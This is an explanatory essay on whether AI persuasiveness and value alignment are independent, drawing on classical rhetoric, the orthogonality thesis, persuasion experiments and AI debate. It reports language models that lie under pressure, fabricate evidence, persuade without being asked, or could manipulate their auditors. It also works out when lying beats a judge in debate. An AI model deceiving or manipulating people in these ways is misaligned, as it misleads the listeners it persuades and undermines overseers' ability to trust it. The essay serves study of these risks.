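# Whether persuasive ability and value alignment are independent in advanced AI systems

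## What it would mean for persuasion and values to be independent

An open question in AI safety is whether an AI system's persuasive skill is related to how good its values are. A more persuasive system might be more likely to have good values, or more likely to have bad ones, or its skill might not indicate anything about its values.

Whether persuasive ability and values are independent affects how people should treat advice they cannot fully check. A patient rarely knows enough to test every step of her doctor's reasoning, so she relies partly on how well the doctor explains it. If arguing well is a sign of good values in AI systems, then finding a system convincing is some reason to trust it. If arguing well is a sign of bad values, finding a system convincing is a reason to be wary. If it is a sign of neither, people need other grounds for trust, such as knowledge of how the developer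 trained the system. People already face this problem. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive by text than champion debaters and professional canvassers, and they warn that a system with bad aims could use that ability on its auditors.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. A system's persuasive capability is how far it can shift a listener's beliefs or actions when it tries to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) divides persuasion by method. Rational persuasion openly states the speaker's goal and offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses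 the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation in which the speaker deliberately causes a false belief.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that some writers use "persuasion" only for rational persuasion. That would settle part of the question by definition, since a good persuader would then have to respect the listener's reason. The broad sense, which includes manipulation, leaves the question open. It also fits the experiments better, because a person or model instructed to change someone's opinion will probably mix rational and manipulative methods.

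Fair methods of persuasion can still do harm, as when someone argues a friend in good faith into a ruinous investment. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) gives the case of rational persuasion that does harm because important information was missing. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. On their account, manipulation always does process harm because it fails to respect the listener's own deliberation, but it does outcome harm only if it works and the new belief or action is bad for the listener. Manipulating a friend into giving up cigarettes, for example, could do process harm without outcome harm.

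### Honesty and accuracy

*Lying and Deception* sets out the standard philosophical definition of lying, on which a person lies by saying something she believes is false, whether or not it is, with the intent to deceive. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models sets a broader standard of honesty, which also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading framing. Honesty therefore means not asserting what one believes is false and not trying to create false impressions. Factual accuracy is the share of a speaker's claims that are true, whatever the speaker believes.

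Two people are selling houses with rotten roofs. One tells a buyer that a surveyor inspected the roof last spring, which is true, but dishonestly leaves out that the surveyor condemned it. The other is honest but wrong when he repeats his own surveyor's verdict that the roof is sound, because he doesn't know that the surveyor missed the rot.

With a language model it is harder to say what the speaker believes, or whether "belief" is the right word at all. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when asked in a neutral way. It then puts the model in a situation with a reason to say something false, such as drafting a press statement, and counts a lie if the model contradicts its earlier answer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would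 mean that the two rankings agree perfectly) and *less* honest (−0.60). Those models are now old, and their successors may not show the same pattern, but the result makes it unsafe to read a high score for accuracy as a score for honesty. The benchmark scores the accuracy of a model's beliefs, while a fact-check of a persuasive message scores its claims, so a model that answers correctly when asked neutrally but argues for a falsehood does well on the benchmark's accuracy score and badly on the fact-check.

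Fabrication, presenting evidence that is not in the material given, can come from either failing, and the listener hears the same sentence in both cases. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) calls it deception when the model recognises that the claim has no support and makes it anyway, and hallucination when the model mistakes the claim for real evidence.

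Anthropic's constitution does not count performative assertions as lies. These are assertions that both sides know are not a direct expression of the speaker's own view. A model that writes a persuasive essay at a user's request is therefore not lying to the user, even if the essay argues for something the model would otherwise deny. But in a typical persuasion experiment, the researcher tells the model to persuade someone else, who may not know about the instruction. The model could then deceive that person even though the researcher knows the assertions are performative.

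### Value alignment

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) observes that the phrase "value alignment" has no agreed meaning. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) explains that an AI could align with a person's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests, or with moral values. He argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) similarly looks for principles widely endorsed by the people whose lives the technology affects. In this sense, a system is aligned if it has aims, and limits on its means, that the people affected would endorse on reflection. Those people include anyone the system is persuading.

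Whether persuasion and alignment are independent depends partly on how alignment is defined. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) identifies three ideals that go by that name: reliably doing the task that people set, not worsening harmful trends in society, and not pursuing undesirable effects in the world of the kind that could end in an AI takeover. Suppose a company tells a model to sell a bad pension, and the model sells it very well. The model is aligned by the standard of task reliability, and its persuasive skill is part of that alignment, but it is misaligned by the standard of what the buyers would endorse. Two people could therefore accept the same evidence about the model and still disagree about whether persuasion and alignment go together.

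Alignment also depends on propensity, meaning what a system tends to do without being instructed, rather than what it can do. The usual experiment is a poor measure of propensity because researchers tell the model to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues partly address this by giving a model a hidden goal and varying whether they also tell it to use manipulative techniques. How often the model used these techniques did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) remove the instruction to persuade from the prompt and count how often the model tries anyway.

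### How researchers measure persuasion

The most direct measure of persuasive ability is how much people's attitudes shift compared with a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, had them talk by text with a persuader, and asked them to rate it again. Because ratings can drift between the first and second time people are asked, other participants chatted with an AI about a neutral subject instead. If agreement rises from 40 to 52 after the persuasive chat and from 40 to 42 after the neutral one, the estimated persuasive effect is 10 points.

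The meaning of a result also depends on what the control group does. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read static cards that favoured one side, so a result of zero would mean that talking to the model did no more than one-sided reading. Akbulut and colleagues also let participants commit money to their final position, which guards against counting people as persuaded when they move a slider but change nothing else.

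Researchers can also measure persuasion by which answer a judge chooses. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge; in consultancy, one AI argues for a single answer. If researchers know the right answer, they can compare how often persuaders win with true claims and with false ones. The difference is the truth advantage. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) similarly sets up historical criminal trials as a game in which the court must convict or acquit. The prosecution does best when the court convicts, whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the court does best when it decides correctly. However, a verdict is a coarse measure, because a small shift in the judge's confidence, from 45% to 55%, may flip the decision, while a larger one, from 10% to 40%, may leave it unchanged.

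Researchers can also replace the human listener with a second language model and ask that model for its belief. Wei and colleagues do this with a simulated juror, who states a probability of conviction after each of the prosecutor's messages. If $\mu_0$ is the juror's starting belief and $\mu_T$ the belief after the last message, then persuasive effectiveness is

$$J_{\text{pers}} = \mu_T - \mu_0$$

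so that a juror who starts at 0.1 and ends at 0.6 gives the prosecutor a score of 0.5. This is cheap enough to repeat thousands of times, which makes it usable for training. The weak point is the juror. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports that simulated jurors reproduce several findings from legal psychology, among them early impressions that stick. That is some reassurance, but a simulation can get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong, and a trick that works on a model may not work on a person.

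None of these measures accounts for honesty. A 10-point shift counts the same whether the speaker produced it with evidence or with an invented statistic. Wei and colleagues therefore define "aligned persuasion" with a second quantity, an alignment score $L$ based on the strategies in the transcript. The persuader should make $J_{\text{pers}}$ as large as possible while keeping $L$ at or above a set level.

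### How a language model comes by its manner of arguing

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, including scientific papers, court speeches, advertisements, and scams. After pretraining, the model can continue text in any of these styles and isn't firmly fixed in any one.

Fine-tuning narrows this down by continuing training on a smaller set of chosen examples, so that the model learns to respond as the examples do. Chang and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned a small model on arguments about harmless topics after removing the deliberately deceptive ones.

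In reinforcement learning the developer supplies a score instead of an example to copy. As Gabriel explains it, the system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Wei and colleagues had a model play the prosecutor and rewarded it with

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

where $\mu_3$ is the juror's belief after the third and last message and $r_f$ is a small bonus for laying out the answer in the correct format. Training makes the kinds of argument that score well more frequent. Apart from the formatting bonus this is an outcome-only reward: it pays for the shift in belief and ignores how the prosecutor achieved it.

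Developers also use these methods to instil values. According to *SpecEval* (2025), Anthropic trains its models against a written constitution, while OpenAI maintains a detailed specification of how its models should behave. Overlapping processes therefore shape a model's persuasive habits and its values within one network, which is the main reason to suspect that changing one might disturb the other.

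Prompting changes how a model argues without any training. Hackenburg and colleagues prompted their AI persuaders to rely on supplying information, and in one condition used the prompt to limit replies to about 51 words, compared with an average of 294 for the unrestricted AI. The prompts didn't change the network, and presumably didn't change any values it had.

### Four senses of "independent"

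People who say that persuasion and values are independent may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

- Independence in principle: every combination of persuasive skill and values is possible. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, is a claim of this sort.
- Independence across built systems: among the AI systems that developers actually make, the persuasive ones are neither more nor less likely to be aligned than the rest.
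- Independence under training: training a system to be more persuasive leaves its values as they were, and training its values leaves its persuasive skill as it was.
- Independence within a conversation: the message that would most persuade this listener is no less honest than the other messages the system could send.

It is easy to go from claiming that persuasive ability and values are independent in principle to claiming that they are independent in the systems developers have built. Suppose developers have built 100 models.

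| | Aligned | Misaligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Unpersuasive | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

All four kinds of model exist, so persuasiveness and alignment are independent in principle. Yet 30 of the 40 persuasive models (75%) are misaligned, compared with 33% of the unpersuasive models and 50% of all models. Learning only that a model is persuasive should therefore raise one's estimate that it is misaligned from 50% to 75%. Persuasiveness would be uninformative about alignment only if 20 of the 40 persuasive models were misaligned. These numbers are invented, and swapping the columns would make persuasiveness evidence of alignment instead. In either case, showing that a persuasive and aligned model *can* exist does not establish how common such models are.

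A correlation across existing systems would not show what training does, either. The 30 persuasive and misaligned models might all come from one careless company that sells sales software. The correlation would then reflect who builds persuasive models, and a careful developer could train for persuasion without harm. Or persuasion training might damage a model's values every time, but developers might repair the damage before release, so no correlation would appear among released models. To find out what training does, a researcher has to train a model and compare it before and after. Chang and colleagues did this with their truthful arguments on harmless topics, and the model afterwards attempted persuasion more often without being asked, even in favour of some harmful claims.

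Within a conversation, independence is about which messages a system sends, and it need not send the most persuasive one it can find. Suppose a false statistic would move a particular listener further than any honest argument. An aligned system might be able to invent the statistic and still not use it. It would then persuade less than it could, and a researcher who measured only the change in the listener's beliefs might mistake this for a lack of skill.

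There are three competing views of how persuasion and values are in fact related. The first is that persuasion is a neutral skill that serves good and bad aims equally well. The second, optimistic view is that arguing well goes with caring about truth and with good character more generally. The third, pessimistic view is that persuasion favours the unscrupulous, because a speaker who will bend the truth has more ways to win. Supporters of all three can agree that every combination of persuasive ability and values is possible in principle, so they disagree about the other three senses of independence.

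## The view that persuasion is a neutral skill

On the neutral-skill view, persuasive ability, like strength or wealth, helps people get what they want, whatever that is. Teachers of rhetoric, the art of persuasive speech, defended their trade this way in ancient Greece.

### Gorgias and the boxing teacher

In Plato's *Gorgias*, the rhetoric teacher Gorgias boasts to Socrates that he can persuade patients to accept medicine or surgery they have refused from his brother, a physician. He adds that a rhetorician would beat a physician if the two competed before an assembly for the post of state physician. The same skill could therefore get a sick man treated or give a city a doctor who knows no medicine.

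Gorgias then compares rhetoric to boxing. Suppose a man becomes a skilful boxer and hits his father. Gorgias thinks people should blame the boxer and not his trainer, who taught him to box so that he could defend himself against enemies and wrongdoers. Likewise, if a pupil misuses rhetoric, the pupil is to blame, not the teacher or the art. A trainer who takes on a pupil he knows to be violent seems partly responsible, but that doesn't affect Gorgias's other claim, that the skill works as well on a father as on an attacker.

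Socrates asks whether a rhetorician has to know what is just and unjust. Gorgias says that he does, and that he would teach any pupil who didn't know. Socrates then argues:

1. Someone who has learned carpentry is a carpenter, and someone who has learned medicine is a physician.
2. In the same way, someone who has learned justice is just.
3. A just person never wants to do injustice.
4. Every rhetorician has learned justice, so no rhetorician will misuse rhetoric.

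If this is right, the bad pupil in Gorgias's defence can't exist. Polus, a younger teacher of rhetoric, objects that Gorgias was merely ashamed to deny that a rhetorician must know about justice. The argument fails without that premise.

The comparison with carpentry is also weak. Learning carpentry enables a person to build a table, but it doesn't make her want to. If learning justice is similar, it enables her to tell which acts are just, but she may still prefer the unjust ones. If learning justice includes coming to want to act justly, then Socrates is right that nobody who has learned it will misuse rhetoric, but a person could be an excellent speaker without having learned it. Either way, her skill doesn't guarantee that her aims are good. Socrates later calls rhetoric a kind of flattery, so he isn't really an optimist about it.

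### Misuse and usefulness

In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle accepts that an unjust speaker can do great harm but doesn't think this counts against rhetoric. He says people can misuse every good thing except virtue, and above all the most useful things, such as strength, health, wealth and generalship. It follows that persuasive skill isn't a virtue. He also thinks that moral purpose, not ability, makes someone a sophist, or dishonest arguer.

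It may not be possible to teach only the honest half of the skill. According to Aristotle, the same art lets a speaker recognise both real and merely apparent means of persuasion. A lawyer who can explain why her opponent's speech is misleading knows a good deal about how to write a misleading speech. Similarly, an AI system that can warn a user about a manipulative sales pitch could presumably write one. Aristotle wants speakers to be able to argue both sides of a question so that they can see the facts clearly and answer an unfair opponent, although he says they must not make people believe what is wrong. He only partly supports the neutral view, because he also thinks truth is naturally easier to argue for.

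The Christian theologian Augustine argues in *De doctrina christiana* that good people should learn rhetoric because it can serve either truth or falsehood. Those who spread falsehoods already know how to be brief, clear and plausible. If defenders of the truth refuse to learn the same skills, they will be dull and hard to believe, and the liars will be as persuasive as before. Augustine assumes, without argument, that good people will still be good after they learn rhetoric, which is independence under training. A developer who trains an honest model to be more persuasive, hoping for a good advocate for true claims, makes the same assumption.

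In the Roman statesman Cicero's dialogue on the ideal orator, one speaker warns that the more powerful eloquence is, the more it needs to be combined with honesty and good judgement, and that teaching it to people without these qualities is like giving weapons to madmen. This warning is compatible with the view that persuasion is neutral. A quack who convinces 60 of every 100 patients to take a poisonous cure does more harm than one who convinces 5. Being persuasive doesn't show that someone is a quack, but it makes it more important to find out whether he is.

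### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known modern version of the neutral view, which is about intelligence in general. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as two axes "along which possible agents can freely vary", so that nearly any combination is possible. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end, and "final goal" to mean something an agent wants for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

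He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Similarly, a system that wanted above all to be unpersuasive might not stay persuasive.

The argument for a version of the thesis about persuasion goes like this:

1. To persuade someone, a system has to predict how he would respond to different messages and find one that would lead him to the intended belief.
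2. Prediction and finding means to an end are parts of intelligence in Bostrom's sense, so persuasive capability is largely intelligence applied to listeners.
3. Knowing which message would convince someone doesn't make a system want to convince him, or want to convince him of one thing rather than another.
4. So more or less any level of persuasive capability could in principle go with more or less any aims.

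Values also include limits on means, and a simple model shows where these come in. Let $M$ be the set of messages the system could send, and let $p(B \mid m)$ be the probability that the listener believes a claim $B$ after reading message $m$. The most persuasive message is

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M} \; p(B \mid m)$$

A skilled persuader estimates these probabilities accurately and searches well for the best message. Its aims determine $B$. A persuader that switches from arguing that a vaccine is safe to arguing that the vaccine is dangerous can use the same knowledge of the listener. Its limits on means determine which messages in $M$ it will send. A system that refuses to lie may still be able to predict accurately how well each lie would have worked.

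The most important premise is that knowing how to convince people doesn't imply any particular aim. It resembles the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone to act without a desire. A charity worker and a fraudster might both know that a photograph of one hungry child will raise more money than a table of statistics, but want the money for different things.

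Bostrom says his thesis gets support from Hume but doesn't depend on him. Even if some beliefs motivate people on their own, a strong enough desire might override them, or a very intelligent agent might never acquire them.

The version about persuasion seems to need even weaker assumptions about motivation. A critic of Hume may think that believing "I ought to help" moves a person to help, but it is much harder to think that believing "this listener trusts doctors" moves a person to do anything in particular. However, a persuader who argues about ethics also has to understand moral ideas, and a critic could say that this understanding brings good aims with it.

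### Whether a rational agent would have to be moral

Critics of the orthogonality thesis have argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see what is morally right and do it. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, examines a version he attributes to Häggström. If there are objective, knowable moral truths, a superintelligence, meaning an AI vastly more intelligent than humans, would know them. Suppose moral internalism is also true, so that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. It seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

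These assumptions are fairly popular. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards the existence of objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. He thinks people who believe in objective moral truths are more likely to reject internalism, so the two groups may not overlap much.

Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. A professor might write excellent papers about moral duty and feel no inclination to do his own duty. Internalists can accept that he exists as long as they say he isn't sincerely judging that he ought to do it, perhaps because he uses the word "ought" without fully meaning it. In the same way, internalism doesn't rule out a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone.

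The reply works especially well for persuasion. The professor might give a lecture that persuades his students to donate half their income to the poor. He can do that without being moved himself, though he needs to know what will move them.

Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence, so he can agree with a critic who says that an agent who ignores morality isn't fully rational. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who doesn't care about any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at rearranging his life so that all his pain falls on Tuesdays. Similarly, a persuader with terrible aims might be irrational in Parfit's sense and still be very good at changing minds.

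Another objection is that moral ability and general intelligence develop together. Dung reports that Müller and Cannon expect a superintelligence to be able to reconsider its goals, since humans can. He also reports Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support.

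Dung answers that these are claims about abilities, while the orthogonality thesis is about goals. A system that only wanted to make paperclips might be able to reconsider that goal but have no motive to change it, because it would probably make fewer paperclips with a new one. People do revise their goals, but Dung replies that a system's final goal may be more like the human drives for food and oxygen, which people don't revise.

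His answer is convincing if responding to an ethical consideration means recognising it. If it means caring about that consideration, Railton's suggestion is also about motivation, and testing it requires evidence about how systems learn. As Dung notes, Railton doesn't claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. Railton could therefore be right without refuting the orthogonality thesis. But if he is right, immoral superintelligences would be rare, and the thesis would matter much less in practice.

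### Possible and likely combinations

The word "orthogonal" makes it easy to confuse what is possible with what is likely, because statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated". On a chart of people's heights and weights, the axes are at right angles and a person could be at almost any point, but tall people still tend to be heavier. Each point on Bostrom's graph is likewise a possible agent, and the graph doesn't show how many agents of each kind people will build.

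Bostrom explains in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis is about what is logically possible and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any chosen goal. Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* and also argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals *can* exist.

Bostrom also claims in the same paper that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. This claim does bear on likelihood, but it doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis and needs its own evidence. It also seems less obvious for language models, because they are pretrained on human writing.

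How common each combination of persuasive ability and alignment is depends on how developers train and select their systems. A school that teaches rhetoric and ethics together, and expels anyone who does badly at either, will tend to produce graduates who are both eloquent and decent, even though neither quality requires the other. If a school rewards its pupils only for winning court cases, they might become eloquent while learning not to care whether their clients are guilty. AI developers similarly decide what to reward and which models to release.

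A defender of the neutral view could reply that AI training methods themselves separate skill from goals. Dung points out that developers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to excel at earning more or less any reward. For example, a system rewarded for its score in a video game may become very good at collecting points by moving in circles forever, without playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether developers could also use such a wide variety of rewards to train the broad abilities needed for complex real-world tasks.

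Even if they could, this wouldn't show that training affects skill and goals independently. The system in Dung's example gets both its skill and its goal from the same reward. Developers could have produced a different goal by choosing a different reward, but any reward they choose affects both. If they reward a model for changing people's minds, it may become more persuasive and also more inclined to change people's minds whether or not its claims are true.

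The neutral-skill view therefore gives good grounds for believing that persuasive ability and value alignment are independent in principle, but not in the other senses. The orthogonality thesis is not a reason to treat an AI system's persuasiveness as uninformative about its values, because that would require the two to be independent across the systems that have been built.

Whether persuasive ability and value alignment are independent within a conversation is also an open question. If a persuader refuses to send some of the messages in $M$, the most persuasive message left can't be more persuasive than the best one in $M$, but it might be just as persuasive, depending on the listener. An invented statistic may be more convincing than any honest argument to someone who checks nothing, but a listener who checks every source may find an honest argument the most convincing.

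## The view that good argument goes with truth and good character

The optimistic view of persuasion rests on two claims that are easy to confuse, that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood and that good people are more persuasive speakers. Either could be true without the other, because the first is about the position being argued and the second is about the speaker. A swindler on trial for theft may be innocent, and an honest doctor may recommend a treatment that doesn't work.

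### Truth's natural advantage

Aristotle holds in *Rhetoric* that true and just things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites, because people have a good enough instinct for truth and usually arrive at it. When judges decide wrongly, he blames the speakers on the right side for arguing badly.

A difference in skill can therefore outweigh the advantage of being right. Suppose a skilled lawyer wins 70% of her cases when her client is in the right and 50% when he is in the wrong, while a clumsy lawyer wins 40% and 20%. Being in the right adds 20 points to each lawyer's win rate, but the skilled lawyer wins more often with bad cases than the clumsy one does with good cases. If each takes equal numbers of good and bad cases, the client is in the right in 58% of the skilled lawyer's wins and 67% of the clumsy lawyer's. Being right can therefore help every speaker even though a skilled speaker's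 success is weaker evidence that she is right.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill is more cautious in *On Liberty* (1859). He thinks persecution can stop a true opinion from spreading as easily as a false one, and that the real advantage of truth is that people in later ages will generally rediscover it. Later rediscovery is little help to someone who has to decide now, such as a patient choosing a treatment.

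In his Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for the good side than for the bad side. He thinks violence, emotional rhetoric and documentaries are symmetric. A health agency can make a moving film about a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man who got cancer from asbestos and owes his life to tobacco-funded research. He expects both films to convince people if the film-makers are equally good, whatever the facts are.

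He restricts his claim to ideal conditions, which he says may never occur. At a minimum, two people who disagree must talk willingly, respect each other, accept that they might be wrong, stick to the subject, and have no audience that wants them to score points. Even then, he expects debate to change minds very slowly. Someone who chats with an AI salesman has few of these protections.

Alexander also treats the side that is right and the good side as the same. Logic helps whoever has the facts right, and a cruel landlord may be right that his tenant owes him rent. And a speaker who starts from a false premise that nobody questions can reason perfectly and still reach a false conclusion.

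In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), Alexander himself considers that reasoned argument may sometimes favour the wrong side. Suppose villagers soak a poisonous root for days before eating it, knowing only that their grandparents did the same. A visitor who argues that soaking wastes time will have better arguments than they do, and if the visitor persuades them, they may poison themselves. Davis Kingsley replied to Alexander that year, arguing that some weapons favour the bad side, as GreaterWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* notes.

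### Whether a good deceiver has to know the truth

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates says that a skilled speaker can make the same act seem just to an audience at one time and unjust at another. Phaedrus, his companion, has heard that such a speaker only needs to know what will seem just to the crowd, because persuasion comes from what seems true. Socrates disagrees:

1. People are deceived when they mistake one thing for another that resembles it.
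2. A speaker who leads them from a thing to its opposite is less likely to be noticed if he moves in small steps.
3. To choose the steps, he has to know accurately how similar things are to each other.
4. He can't know how closely other things resemble a given thing if he doesn't know the truth about that thing.
5. So anyone who wants to deceive others reliably, without being deceived himself, has to know the truth.

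For example, an accountant who hides a theft needs to know the real figures to keep the false ones close to them. Someone who didn't understand the accounts would probably give himself away.

Even if the argument succeeds, it connects persuasive skill with knowledge, not with goodness. The accountant knows the truth better than anyone, but she uses it to steal, and her knowledge doesn't make her claims any truer. If the same holds for AI, persuasive systems should tend to have accurate beliefs but might still be dishonest, as Ren and colleagues' results suggest.

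The argument also seems too strong. Plato has Socrates imagine urging Phaedrus to buy a horse when neither of them knows what a horse is. Socrates knows only that Phaedrus thinks a horse is the tame animal with the longest ears, so he could persuade him to buy a donkey. Plato meant the example to show that ignorant speakers are dangerous, but it also suggests that a speaker can persuade an ignorant listener by knowing what the listener believes. Knowing the truth matters more when the listener knows something about the subject.

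### Why lying might lose in a debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned the idea that truth has an advantage into a proposal for training AI. Developers often train a system by having people judge what it does, but people may be unable to judge its answers to very hard questions. The proposal is to have two AI systems debate the answer in short statements before a human judge, each trying only to win.

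The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. If it is, they hope that two debaters playing as well as they can will try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

Their clearest illustration is about counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice says there are 7 primes between 0 and 15, when there are 6.

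1. The judge asks her to split the total. She says there are 4 primes from 0 to 7, which is true, and 3 from 8 to 15, which is false.
2. Her opponent, Bob, challenges the second half. She says there is 1 prime from 8 to 11 and there are 2 from 12 to 15.
3. Bob challenges the range from 12 to 15. She says there is 1 prime in each half of it.
4. Bob challenges 14 and 15. Alice has to say that one of them is prime, and the judge can check that neither is.

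If Alice's total is false, at least one of its parts must be false too, wherever she puts the error. Each challenge halves the range, so Bob would need only about 20 challenges to expose a false count among a million numbers. The judge has to add up a few numbers and check one or two at the end, although he could never have counted all the primes himself. Bob can't find a false part if Alice gives the true total and splits it correctly.

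Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. Let $H(q, x, y) = 1$ mean that the judge sides with Alice after hearing the question $q$, her statement $x$ and Bob's reply $y$. In a debate with one statement each, Alice can be sure of winning if

$$\exists x \, \forall y \; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

that is, if she can make some statement that survives every possible reply. Longer debates add more statements and replies. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect debaters and enough turns, a judge who can only do quick computations can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them directly would take far too long. They stress that this is only an analogy, because real judges are people and real training won't produce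 perfect debaters.

In the prime example, Bob can always find the false part. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a harder case, in which a dishonest debater gives an argument so obscure that the opponent can only guess where the flaw is. If one of 200 steps is false and Bob has time to challenge only one, he has a 0.5% chance of picking the false step. Kovařík and Carey point out in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer to ordinary questions, such as which restaurant to visit or which immigration policy is better.

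The judge also needs evidence that the debaters can't fake. As Irving and colleagues put it, nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed. An AI that invents a quotation can win if neither its opponent nor the judge can check the source.

The original proposal also tells judges to vote against any debater they catch lying. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) explains that if lies are easier to refute than truths, this rule means that the best debaters should never lie. In practice it matters how often judges catch lies. Suppose an honest argument wins half the time, while a lie wins 80% of the time if nobody catches it and never wins otherwise. If the judge catches a share $c$ of lies, lying pays when

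$$0.8(1 - c) > 0.5$$

which is when the judge catches fewer than 37.5% of them.

A debater doesn't need good values to be honest in a debate. One that cares only about winning would tell the truth if the judge catches half of all lies, but might start lying if the judge catches only a quarter. So its honesty in a debate is a reason to believe what it says there, but only weak evidence that it would be honest with someone who can't check its claims.

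### Reputation as a reason to be good

The second optimistic claim is about the speaker's character. The Athenian teacher of rhetoric Isocrates, in *Antidosis*, a defence speech for an imaginary trial, says that no art can make depraved people honest and just. He nevertheless thinks people become better if they want to speak well, for three reasons:

- Someone who wants to give a speech that deserves praise will choose a great and honourable cause, not a petty quarrel.
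- He will look for the most admirable examples to use in it, and getting used to thinking about them will influence the rest of his life.
- He will try to earn a good name, because people find words more convincing when the speaker has a good reputation.

The first reason applies best to speakers who want admiration and can choose their subjects. A lawyer paid to win a petty quarrel may be very persuasive without choosing an honourable cause.

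The second claim is that practising persuasion with good material improves the speaker's character. This could be true of people or AI, but it would need evidence in both cases. Chang and colleagues' experiment with truthful arguments on harmless topics involved only one small model, but it suggests that good material doesn't guarantee a good result.

The third reason is the strongest. Isocrates points out that a proof supports only the point it is about, while a good reputation supports everything the speaker says. However, he infers that someone who wants an honourable name will strive to be honourable, which doesn't always follow. A merchant might give honest weight for 20 years so that people will trust him with their savings, and look just like an honest merchant until the day he runs off with the money.

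Isocrates answers that people who rob others or falsify accounts are wrong to think they gain from it, because nobody is more miserable or lives in greater disgrace. If so, the merchant has misjudged his own interests. But a thief who never gets caught isn't disgraced, and Isocrates doesn't show that thieves always get caught.

Isocrates also calls the power to speak well the surest sign of a sound understanding, and he calls true and just speech the outward image of a good soul. The second remark is only about true and just speech, so it doesn't imply that all persuasive speakers are good. In the same work he defends teachers of rhetoric with Gorgias's comparison of rhetoric to boxing, which depends on a bad person being able to learn the skill.

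### Quintilian's good man

The Roman teacher Quintilian makes the strongest claim. In *Institutio Oratoria*, he adopts the statesman Cato's definition of an orator as "a good man, skilled in speaking", and says that nobody can be an orator unless he is good.

Some of Quintilian's arguments are about how people become eloquent. He thinks that only a fool would choose vice, since it leads to punishment and a bad conscience, and that a fool will never become an orator. He also thinks vice distracts students from their work. If hunting and the theatre take up too much of a student's time, then greed and envy, which disturb even his sleep, must be much worse. This may describe some students, but it is easy to imagine a calm and patient fraudster, and a language model has no obvious equivalent of lost sleep.

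Quintilian's other arguments are about listeners. Every speaker wants the judge to believe that his case is true and honourable, and Quintilian expects a good man to say true and honourable things more often. A bad man may not be believed even when he tells the truth, because people take his support as a sign that the case is bad. This is Isocrates's point about reputation, and it depends on the judge knowing the speaker's character.

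Quintilian adds that insincerity always shows, and that even the most eloquent speaker stumbles when his words contradict his thoughts. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models. But a speaker can be sincere without being good or right, as when a fanatic fully believes a cruel doctrine.

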